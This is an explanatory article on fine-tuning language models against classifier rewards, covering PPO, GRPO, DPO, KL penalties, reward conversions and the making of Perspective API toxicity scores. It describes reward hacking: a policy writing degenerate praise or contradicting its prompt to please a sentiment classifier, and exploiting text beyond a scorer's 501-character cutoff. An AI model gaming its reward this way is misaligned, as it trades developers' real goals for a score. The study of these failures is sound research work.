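# Using narrow classifiers as reward signals in language model fine-tuning

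## What a classifier reward is and who uses one

A classifier reward is a training signal for a language model that comes from a text classifier. The classifier is a separate, usually much smaller model that scores one attribute of a text, such as toxicity, positive sentiment or grammaticality. Developers have the language model generate text, score the text with the classifier, and adjust the language model to make text that scores well more likely. No person has to judge the text during training. Researchers have used classifier rewards since about 2019 to make models less offensive, test training algorithms and imitate human judges in experiments.

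### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model takes a text, called a prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It produces a continuation, or completion, by drawing one token after another. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already writes fluently. When the training signal is a score instead of a text to copy, the training is a form of reinforcement learning, and the model is called a policy, that field's term for anything that chooses actions. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) defines the policy as the probability distribution over completions that the model gives for each prompt. The reward is a number attached to a completion.

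In each round of training, the policy writes completions for a batch of prompts, the scoring model gives each completion a reward, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to favour completions that scored well. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It raises the probability of tokens that led to a better reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. It also limits how much the policy changes in each round. Once a favoured token has become, say, 20% more probable than it was when the policy wrote the text, raising its probability further doesn't improve PPO's objective. A newer, related algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each completion's reward with those of other completions the policy wrote for the same prompt.

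A text can get a high sentiment score without being sensible English. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, called the reference model, and penalize the policy (the model being trained) for moving away from it. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved by comparing how probable its own texts are under the two models. A text that is twenty times as probable under the policy as under the reference model contributes about 3 nats, the unit of the measure. The KL penalty is the divergence multiplied by a coefficient, beta. The larger beta is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model, even where moving away would raise the reward.

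A narrow classifier learns from individual texts with labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Most chat assistants are trained with a preference-trained reward model instead, which learns from people's choices between responses to the same prompt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimizing the policy against that model under a KL constraint. Training with a narrow classifier uses only the third part, with the classifier in place of the reward model.

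The two kinds of score also mean different things. A sentiment classifier's score of 0.9 describes a single text. A preference-trained reward model learns only from differences between responses, and Han and colleagues show that such data determine the reward only up to a constant that can vary from prompt to prompt. Its scores can therefore be compared between answers to the same prompt, but not necessarily between answers to different prompts.

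### The film-review recipe

The standard teaching example is *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, from TRL, a reinforcement learning library made by the AI company Hugging Face. It trains the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to write favourable film reviews. The model has already had one pass of ordinary training on film reviews from the website IMDb.

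The policy receives the first two to seven tokens of a real IMDb review and adds four to fifteen more. A sentiment classifier then scores the prompt and continuation together. Hugging Face had trained this classifier on the same IMDb reviews, building on BERT, a small language model suited to labelling text. The reward is the classifier's raw output for the "positive" class, before any conversion to a probability. "This movie was really good!!" scores about 2.6 and "this movie was really bad!!" about −2.7. PPO updates the policy, with a KL penalty for moving away from a second, frozen copy of GPT-2. The run takes about two hours on a single graphics processor.

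According to the model card for Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-pos*, the model was trained for 100 steps of 256 samples, or 25,600 in all, though the tutorial's own configuration stops at 20,000. One of the card's examples begins with "I love John's work". Before training, GPT-2 continued with "but I actually have to write language as in", for a reward of −1.9. After training, it continued with "and I hereby recommend this film", for a reward of 4.2. On a sample of 16 openings in the tutorial, the mean reward rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. The same classifier supplied the training reward and produced these figures, so they show that the optimization worked, but not whether a reader would find the reviews more favourable or better written.

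*PPO-GPT2-IMDB* (Syed Sarim Ahsan, 2026), a recent reproduction, used the same models, with the probability of the positive class as the reward, and raised the mean reward from 0.37 to 0.98. Given the opening "I would not recommend this movie because", the trained policy may go on to describe the film as entertaining and suspenseful. Ahsan classes this as reward hacking, the usual name for a policy's use of exploits, which are ways of writing that raise the reward without giving the developers what they wanted. The classifier measures only positive sentiment, so a continuation that contradicts its own prompt loses no reward except through the KL penalty.

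### Three uses

The same loop serves three purposes, and a high score means something different in each.

Some developers use a classifier reward to change how a model behaves for its users. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a safety classifier among its rewards. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines, and trained the classifier to score responses individually. They also used a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, in which an earlier DeepSeek model, rather than a person, had picked the better answer. Each general prompt belonged to one of the two datasets and was rewarded by the corresponding model. The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary. In a project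 like this, the classifier approximates a property that matters to users, so they are affected if the model learns to exploit the classifier and training doesn't correct it.

Other researchers care little about the attribute itself and use the classifier reward as a task for comparing a new training method with older ones. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate how the final policy would differ if one sample had been left out of training, including its effects on later rounds, and use the estimate to filter out harmful samples. They tested the filter on standard control benchmarks and on detoxification. In the detoxification task, a hate-speech classifier supplied the PPO reward for GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, and a separate classifier measured the outcome. Filtering made training more efficient and produced a better final policy than plain PPO. *Dr.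 Post-Training* (2026) uses nearly the same set-up, taken from another TRL example, and also measures toxicity with a classifier that played no part in the reward. For such comparisons to be useful, the classifier reward has to rank the competing methods as a more realistic reward would.

The remaining use is to simulate human judges. The classifier's scores are used to generate artificial choices, which experimenters train on as they would on people's choices. Often the classifier never rewards the final policy directly. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), a small model wrote two continuations for each of 12,000 openings from negative film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored both on a scale from −1 to 1. The experimenters added random noise to the two scores and to a third option, "neither", fixed at zero, and recorded the highest as the simulated person's choice. They then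 trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices. Because they knew the score behind each choice, they could count exactly how often the reward model approved a continuation that the classifier had scored below zero. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) simulates two groups of people, a majority that values only brevity and a minority whose score is 70% sentiment and 30% brevity.

In a simulation of this kind, the classifier is a gold reward, meaning a scoring function that the experiment treats as the truth. Its sentiment scores are therefore correct by definition within the experiment. But real people may not make choices at all like those of a sentiment classifier with noise added.

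### Why people choose classifiers

A classifier mainly saves the expense of labelling. Han and colleagues note that human preference labels often cost far more than generating additional completions, so they study how to pick the few pairs most worth sending to annotators. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes its reinforcement learning stage, with a toxicity classifier in the reward, as "annotation-free". This is true of that stage, but the classifier itself learned from a dataset that had to be labelled once, after which every later training run can use the classifier without further annotation. A classifier can also be used where preference labels don't exist. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a sentiment classifier because the IMDb dataset contains none.

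Scoring is also fast and reproducible. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) tests its method on IMDb with a publicly available sentiment classifier, SiEBERT, and specifies the exact revision, so another laboratory can score the same outputs and get the same numbers. Inexpensive labels also make it practical to repeat whole experiments. Han and colleagues ran 30 independent repetitions of one film-review comparison and 80 of another, each time generating new responses, choosing pairs again and retraining the policy. Human annotators would have had to label the new responses for every repetition.

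Classifier rewards appeal to researchers who study training methods mainly because the reward function is known. An experimenter can compute the reward of any text at any stage and plot it against the KL divergence from the reference model, which shows how much reward each method gains for a given departure from that model. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* always reports the two together for this reason. When Han and colleagues moved from film reviews to dialogue, they no longer had such a function, so they used another language model, GPT-4.1, to pick the better of two answers. An experimenter who uses a classifier knows its score exactly, but may know little about how well that score tracks sentiment as readers perceive it.

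The saving on labels matters less than it once did, because developers can now download preference-trained reward models as easily as classifiers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model, takes its reward from one of these models and collects no new human labels. Its developers found that the scores were unbounded and noisy, and that a higher score did not always mean a better response. They put the stage that uses this reward last to give the policy less time to exploit it. Simulations of human choices have also shifted to such models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a large reward model trained on real feedback, on the grounds that its choices are more complex than the policies being tested and the results are therefore more likely to carry over to people, which would be hard to argue for a narrow classifier.

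### From comment moderation to language models as graders

The film-review recipe dates from roughly 2019 to 2022, when researchers worked mostly on GPT-2 and borrowed classifiers built for other jobs. The best known was Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, describes how Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic came to use it to measure the toxicity of their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. The usual toxicity test was RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations.

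Several early methods used a classifier or a guiding model to steer a language model's choice of words during generation, without retraining it. Others retrained the model using a reward. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) collects results for GPT-2 Large, scored by the toxicity of the worst continuation for each prompt, averaged across prompts. The original model scores 0.385 and the steering method DExperts scores 0.314. Two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and Quark, score 0.218 and 0.196.

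Both lines of work continue. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, steer a newer type of language model with classifiers for toxicity, sentiment and grammatical acceptability. They report that these tasks are close to saturation, with accuracy often near 100%, which makes it hard to distinguish good methods from very good ones. TRL also still has the sentiment example. Hugging Face's *Examples* lists it under an experimental version of the PPO trainer, among exercises in mathematics, Sudoku and web browsing.

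Developers now have scorers for safety training that consider more than the surface of a text. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, so it can judge a response in light of the prompt. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses the probability a guard model assigns to "safe" relative to "unsafe" as a reward, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) applies a guard model to the safety training of a small Qwen model. Moderation endpoints, which are online services that return a harm score for each of several categories, can also supply the reward. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used one for harmful prompts and a preference-trained reward model for harmless ones. They found that this combination balanced safety against needless refusal better than the preference-trained model alone.

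The most flexible scorer is a general language model acting as a grader. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, describes a judge that scores responses to both harmful and harmless tasks, including conversations of several turns and tasks in which the model uses software tools. Even so, reinforcement learning with this judge raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms while lowering compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage of training restored most of the lost compliance but reversed about half the gain in refusals.

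## How a classifier's score is turned into a reward

A developer training on a classifier's output must choose which text the classifier scores, which of its outputs to use as the reward, and how heavily to penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model. Different choices can produce policies that write very different texts, even with the same classifier. These choices matter most for texts that score near the maximum, because texts that successfully exploit the classifier also score there.

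### What the classifier reads

The classifier can read the continuation alone or, as in the film-review recipe, the prompt and continuation together. Most of that recipe's settings come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019), in which GPT-2 continued excerpts from books. The policy read 32 to 64 tokens and added 24, and a classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored the whole passage. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, the corresponding recipe for toxicity, leaves out the prompt when it compares the toxicity of different models.

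If the classifier scores the prompt along with the continuation, an abusive prompt lowers the reward of every continuation, including polite ones. But if it scores only the continuation, it can't detect that "I completely agree" follows an insult.

### Which number becomes the reward

A two-class classifier computes a raw output, or logit, for each class. Subtracting the negative class's logit from the positive one's gives the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the positive class and log is the natural logarithm. For "this movie was really good!!", the film-review classifier's logits are 2.56 for positive and −2.29 for negative, so the log-odds are 4.85 and p is 0.992. For "this movie was really bad!!", the log-odds are −5.06 and p is 0.006.

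Developers have used several of these numbers as rewards. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used a probability, Perspective API's score, inverted so that 1 means non-toxic. Ziegler and colleagues used the log-odds. The film-review recipe uses the positive class's logit, which is about half the log-odds in the two examples above. A developer can also use only the label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) adds the label to the probability, so the reward is p for a text that the classifier labels negative and 1 + p for one that it labels positive. The reward therefore jumps by 1 at the boundary between the labels.

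A reward can be computed from a dictionary of rated words instead of a trained classifier. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023) uses VADER, a dictionary in which people have rated words from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The reward is the sum of the ratings of all words in the prompt and continuation, divided by 5 and clamped between −10 and 10. Without the clamp, PPO training collapsed. Because the ratings are summed rather than averaged, each additional positive word raises the reward until it reaches the cap, which takes seventeen words rated +3.

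The rewards p, log p and the log-odds differ mainly in how much they count an improvement at different points on the scale. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 0.009 to a reward of p, but about 2.3 to log p and to the log-odds. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.009 to p and to log p, but about 2.3 to the log-odds. So log p rewards a policy mainly for improving texts with low scores, while the log-odds reward it just as much for raising a score that is already close to 1.

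Hugging Face tried the probability, a logarithm of the score and the raw logit in its toxicity recipe, and found that training converged most smoothly with the logit, probably because most continuations weren't toxic. The smallest model in the recipe had a mean toxicity score of 0.02. When nearly every text has a p close to 1, p and log p vary little between texts, while the logit still varies. But a smooth training curve isn't evidence of better text, and the logit's sensitivity near the top of the scale also helps the model exploit the classifier, as the worked example below shows.

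If the classifier reads the prompt, the choice of which number to use as the reward also affects how much the prompt matters. Suppose a hostile prompt lowers the log-odds of every continuation by 3. If the reward is the log-odds, the gap in reward between any two continuations stays the same. If the reward is log p, the gap between two continuations that would otherwise have log-odds of 1 and 3 grows from 0.26 to 1.43, so the policy has over five times as much to gain from choosing the better continuation after a hostile prompt.

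Adding the log-odds from several classifiers can give two texts the same reward even when one is much less likely to have all the properties. Suppose one text has a probability of 0.9 on each of two properties, and another has 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The sum of the log-odds is the same for both. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use these numbers to argue for adding log-probabilities instead. If the two judgements are independent given the text, that sum is the log of the probability that the text has both properties. This probability is 1.8 times as high for the first text as for the second.

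Scores can also differ in scale. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which is unrelated to Lu and colleagues' Quark, combines 0/1 labels with unbounded logits. It rescales each reward using a fixed mean and standard deviation, because statistics recomputed during training shift as the policy changes and make the updates oscillate.

### The penalized reward and its optimum

Write x for the prompt, y for the continuation, π for the policy, ρ for the reference model and β for beta, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues train on the reward

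R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where r is the classifier's reward. Averaged over the policy's own continuations, the second term is β times the KL divergence. Training therefore looks for the policy with the highest average of r minus β times the divergence.

That policy has a simple form. Multiply each continuation's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Call the result q:

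q(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(q/ρ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the penalized reward, the ρ terms cancel and leave

R(x, y) = β log Z(x) − β log( π(y|x) / q(y|x) )

The average of R is therefore β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from q. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. So the average is highest when π equals q.

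Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes Z but not q. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and build their method on it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. In the film-review recipe, β starts at 0.2, and the logits of the "good" and "bad" sentences differ by 5.3. At the optimum for that β, the ratio of the "good" sentence's probability to the "bad" sentence's would be about 300 billion times what it was before training.

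Actual training runs stop well short of such extremes. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, PPO's reward was still clearly below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula for q describes the optimal policy, which a short run may never reach.

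### Conditioning on an attribute

With one choice of reward, the optimum has a familiar meaning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take r to be the log of the probability that a text is, say, non-offensive, and set β to 1. Then exp(r/β) is simply p, and

q(y|x) = ρ(y|x) p(y) / Z(x)

This is Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the classifier as the likelihood, and Z as the probability that a text drawn from the reference model is non-offensive. The optimal policy has the same distribution as the reference model's non-offensive texts. Sampling from the reference model and accepting each text with probability p would give the same distribution without any training.

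This choice also limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. Since p is at most 1, no text can become more than 1/Z times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the KL divergence can't exceed log(1/Z). That limit is 0.7 nats if half of the reference model's texts already have the attribute, and 6.9 nats if one in a thousand does.

For other values of β, the optimum multiplies the reference probability by p raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.5, p is squared, as if two independent judges had to approve each text. With β at 0.1, p is raised to the tenth power, as if ten judges had to approve it. A smaller β therefore shifts more probability toward texts with high classifier scores, and as β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text.

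Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, even a reward that captured people's preferences perfectly would train the model to repeat the single text with the highest reward. In their view, the penalty changes the problem from finding one best answer to adjusting a distribution over texts.

The same scheme can enforce a hard rule. To ban swear words, one can multiply the reference probability by 0 for texts that contain them and by 1 for the rest, which doesn't change the relative probabilities of the clean texts. Using a 0/1 label as an ordinary reward makes texts with swear words less likely but doesn't rule them out. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the probability of a clean text relative to one with swear words by about 22,000.

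The Bayesian reading separates two ways training can go wrong: the developer may define the wrong target distribution, or training may fail to reach the right one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reading has limits. It doesn't explain why reward in practice grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and it gives little guidance on choosing settings. It also depends on p being a correct probability, because otherwise the policy conditions on the classifier's approval rather than on the attribute itself.

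### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only four possible continuations. A is lukewarm, B is favourable, C is enthusiastic, and D is a degenerate string of praise words that no reader would want. The classifier gives D the highest score. The table shows the optimal policy for different rewards, calculated from the formula for q.

| | A | B | C | D (degenerate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
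| Classifier's p | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Optimum for log p, β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Optimum for log-odds, β = 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Optimum for p, β = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Optimum for log p, β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Optimum for log-odds, β = 1.43 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

If the reward is log p and β = 1, the weight of each continuation is its reference probability times p. D's weight is 0.01 × 0.999, or just under 0.01, out of a total of 0.62. If the reward is the log-odds instead, exp(r) is p/(1−p), which is 1 for A, 9 for B, 99 for C and 999 for D. D's weight is then 9.99 out of a total of 16.9, so the degenerate text gets more than half of the probability.

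These two rows aren't quite comparable, since the log-odds policy has moved 2.6 nats from the reference model and the log p policy only 0.04. The last two rows correct for this by comparing policies that are both about 1.3 nats from the reference model, but D has a probability of 0.07 under log p and 0.31 under the log-odds. The difference comes from how the two rewards treat scores near 1. Wang and colleagues calculate that, at β = 1, raising a text's score from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its relative probability by 10 with the log-odds and by only 1.01 with log p. They doubt that a learned reward can reliably tell two such texts apart. If it can't, the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

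The classifier gives D the best score, so no conversion of p can show that D is degenerate. Only D's low probability under the reference model counts against it, and a small enough β overrides that. D becomes the most probable continuation when β falls below about 1.5 if the reward is the log-odds, or below about 0.0065 if it is p or log p. Real degenerate texts are usually far rarer than one in a hundred under the reference model, but the log-odds have no upper limit, so a high enough score can outweigh any rarity. A reward of p, by contrast, can favour one text over another by a factor of at most 22,000 at β = 0.1.

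Wang and colleagues tested a version of the log p conversion on preference-trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the two rewards were combined, the converted scores gave larger improvements at every level of KL divergence than the raw scores, which correspond to log-odds. With the raw scores, performance also fell once the policy had moved far from its starting point. According to *InfAlign* (2024), the best conversion depends on the reference model and on how developers will use the policy after training, as well as on the reward. For instance, it matters whether they will generate several answers and keep the best.

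### Steering beta towards a KL target

It is hard to know in advance which β will give a sensible policy. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust β. After each batch it computes the relative error and updates β:

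e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the relative error of 0.5 is limited to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the policy is at 5.4 nats, β falls by 1%. The small steps keep one unusual batch from disrupting training, but β takes about 35 batches to double at 2% per batch. In experiments with human labels, the target was 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones.

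The film-review recipe has a slower controller, with a target of 6 nats. Each batch of 256 texts can change β by at most about 0.5%, so β can fall by no more than a third over the whole run. Hugging Face notes that the policy probably hasn't reached the target by the end, and suggests longer training or a higher initial β.

Divergence targets from different programs aren't always comparable. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses targets of only 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 to train GPT-2 on a similar film-review task, probably because it averages the divergence over tokens instead of summing it over the continuation.

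With a controller, the scale of the reward matters much less. If a developer doubles every reward, β eventually doubles too, and the policy ends up the same. The shape of the reward still matters. The last two rows of the table show that, at the same divergence, log p and the log-odds favour different texts.

Developers can also skip the penalty and stop training when the divergence reaches a limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit penalty often adds little to early stopping. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty raised the training reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward. Even without a penalty, PPO restrains the policy somewhat by limiting each update. The exact Bayesian result doesn't cover early stopping or PPO's limit, though the policies may behave similarly in practice.

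### Five ways to use the score

Once the reward is fixed, developers can choose among several optimization methods. Some use the size of the scores and others use only their order, which determines whether the conversions above have any effect.

PPO uses the size of the classifier's score. The classifier scores only the finished text, so the usual implementation assigns the score to the last token, while applying the KL penalty at every token. A second output of the model, the value head, predicts the reward from the text so far, and the difference between the outcome and this prediction determines which tokens PPO favours. A few very large rewards can therefore produce very large updates, which may be why Marks and colleagues had to clamp their rewards.

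GRPO has no value head. It compares the continuations in a group by their advantages, calculated by subtracting the group's mean reward from each continuation's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged, so log-odds and half the log-odds are equivalent as rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the reward is the classifier's probability, four continuations with probabilities of 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.999 get advantages of −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70, although no reader could be expected to notice the differences in sentiment between them.

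In a group of two, the better continuation always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between them. The conversion of the score then has no effect at all. Vojnovic and Yun also show that GRPO's version of the KL penalty leads to a different optimum from the exponential one. Leaving aside the limit on each update, the policy settles where

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) / (1 − A(y)/β)

and A(y) is the average advantage of y in groups drawn from the policy itself. No continuation's average advantage can exceed β, so when β is small the policy has to concentrate on the winners. In the worked example, with groups of two and β at 0.04, the default in TRL when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, the degenerate text D ends up with a probability of 0.96. To get the exponential optimum back, developers have to use the ordinary KL divergence and stop dividing by the standard deviation.

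Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy. The developer draws n continuations from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. A text can become at most n times as probable as it was under the reference model, so n, like β, limits how far the output can move from that model. With n = 16, the four continuations in the example have probabilities of 0.003, 0.44, 0.41 and 0.15. The drawback is that the model must generate n texts for every user prompt. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment, which used a preference-trained reward model, the benefit levelled off at about n = 128.

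Quark also relies on the order of the rewards. Lu and colleagues collect texts from the policy, sort them by reward and divide them into five equal groups. They prefix each text with a special token for its group and train the model in the ordinary way to predict the text given the token, with a KL penalty in the training loss. To generate new texts, they supply the token for the best group, then add the results to the collection and sort again. In the worked example, the best fifth of the reference model's texts would be 75% B, 20% C and 5% D, so the first round's target is a fairly harmless mixture. Later rounds start from an improved policy and select more strictly.

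Quark scored slightly better than PPO on toxicity and produced somewhat more fluent text. But when Lu and colleagues asked people to compare the two methods' continuations of the standard toxicity prompts, the raters judged Quark's less toxic in 12% of cases and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. Quark's small advantage in toxicity score didn't correspond to a difference the raters noticed.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of texts, in each of which one is the winner. Rafailov and colleagues start from the rearranged formula r = β log(q/ρ) + β log Z. When one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's, Z cancels, and the difference depends only on the policy and the reference model. Their loss for a pair with winner w and loser l is

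loss = −log σ( β log( π(w|x)/ρ(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x)/ρ(l|x) ) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The model thus learns from the pairs directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues drew four continuations per opening, formed all six pairs, and had a sentiment classifier pick each winner.

Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved a higher classifier score than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's score. Since the two methods are meant to optimize the same objective, Rafailov and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO optimizes it more efficiently.

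If the text with the higher p is always labelled the winner, a pair scoring 0.51 and 0.50 counts as much as one scoring 0.99 and 0.01. The loss also keeps falling as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser, so β no longer sets a finite stopping point. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* restores some of the lost information by requiring a wider margin between winner and loser when the gap in their rewards is larger.

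*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* instead converts p to log-odds and uses them to label pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options, in which the first wins with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). In the worked example, D would beat C 91% of the time. With enough of these labels, DPO's target is the log-odds optimum, which gives D a probability of 0.59 at β = 1. If the labels came from log p, D would beat C only 50.2% of the time, so the choice between log-odds and log p still matters, but it is now made during labelling.

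### When every sample gets the same score

All these methods depend on differences between scores. If every continuation of a prompt gets the same score, GRPO sets all advantages to zero, and only the KL penalty updates the policy, pulling it back towards the reference model. PPO's value head learns to predict the constant reward, after which no token looks better than expected. Best-of-n picks at random, and Quark assigns texts to groups arbitrarily, so its reward tokens carry no information. DPO has no preferred continuation to learn from.

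GRPO learns nothing about toxicity from a group of continuations that all receive the same reward. Such ties are common when the reward is a 0/1 label and the unwanted behaviour is rare. If 2% of continuations are toxic, about 85% of groups of eight contain no toxic ones. A continuous score avoids exact ties, but when every text in a group is harmless, the differences between their scores may have little to do with toxicity, and GRPO magnifies them anyway.

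Developers can choose prompts that produce more variety. Hugging Face's toxicity recipe keeps only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, so that the policy writes toxic continuations often enough to learn from them. On a separate set of toxic comments, the mean toxicity of continuations from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo fell from 0.188 to 0.092 after fine-tuning. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it fell only from 0.170 to 0.151. Hugging Face suggests that using larger batches and training more of the model's layers might improve GPT-J's result.

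## What toxicity and sentiment classifiers measure

The toxicity figures for GPT-Neo and GPT-J are classifier scores, as are most published results of training on a classifier reward. Whether a lower score means less offensive text depends on how the classifier was made. Its developers define the property they care about, pay people to label texts under that definition, and train a model to reproduce the labels, and each of these steps can lose part of the property.

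Perspective API, a comment-moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is the best documented case. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to remove toxic text from training data in another 29.

### From a definition to a score

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, so they defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

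That link between toxicity and leaving is disputed. The 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there. A post can repel some readers even as it holds the attention of others. The definition also fits language models poorly, because a model continuing a sentence from a web page isn't in a discussion that anyone could leave.

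The labels follow a looser rule than the public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. The workers' instructions covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave, so either condition was enough. A friendly message with a swear word in it can therefore get a toxic label even if nobody would leave because of it.

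Jigsaw then combined the ratings into a single label per comment, which hides how much people disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. The raters disagreed to some degree on 85% of the comments. Holding other factors constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important. The label therefore depends on who does the rating, and Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were.

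The classifier also scores a text without its context, so it barely distinguishes an insult from a quotation of that insult by someone objecting to it. According to the 2026 review, it scores only the first 501 characters (roughly 80 to 90 English words), a limit that the published documentation doesn't mention. The limit doesn't affect the short continuations in the usual toxicity experiments, but it would exclude most of a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs. A policy could generate anything after the cut-off without affecting its reward.

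The score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A mild insult that everyone recognizes can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers would miss.

The score is not a reliable probability either. Jigsaw normalized it against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If it were a perfectly accurate probability for such a dataset, a score of 0.9 would be nine times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. At that ratio, if only 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, the odds that a continuation with this score is toxic are 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%.

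This error changes the optimal policy if the reward is p or log p. It doesn't if the reward is the log-odds, because a change in how common toxicity is shifts the log-odds of every text by the same amount.

### How well toxicity scores match human judgements

Perspective performs well on the task Jigsaw built it for. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) tested it on comments that websites had sent to the service and that annotators had labelled for toxicity. The English model reached an AUC of 97.4%, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would give 50%.

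Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited Perspective and four competing services on four public datasets, each split evenly between hateful or toxic texts and harmless ones. The table gives Perspective's results and the best AUC among the five services.

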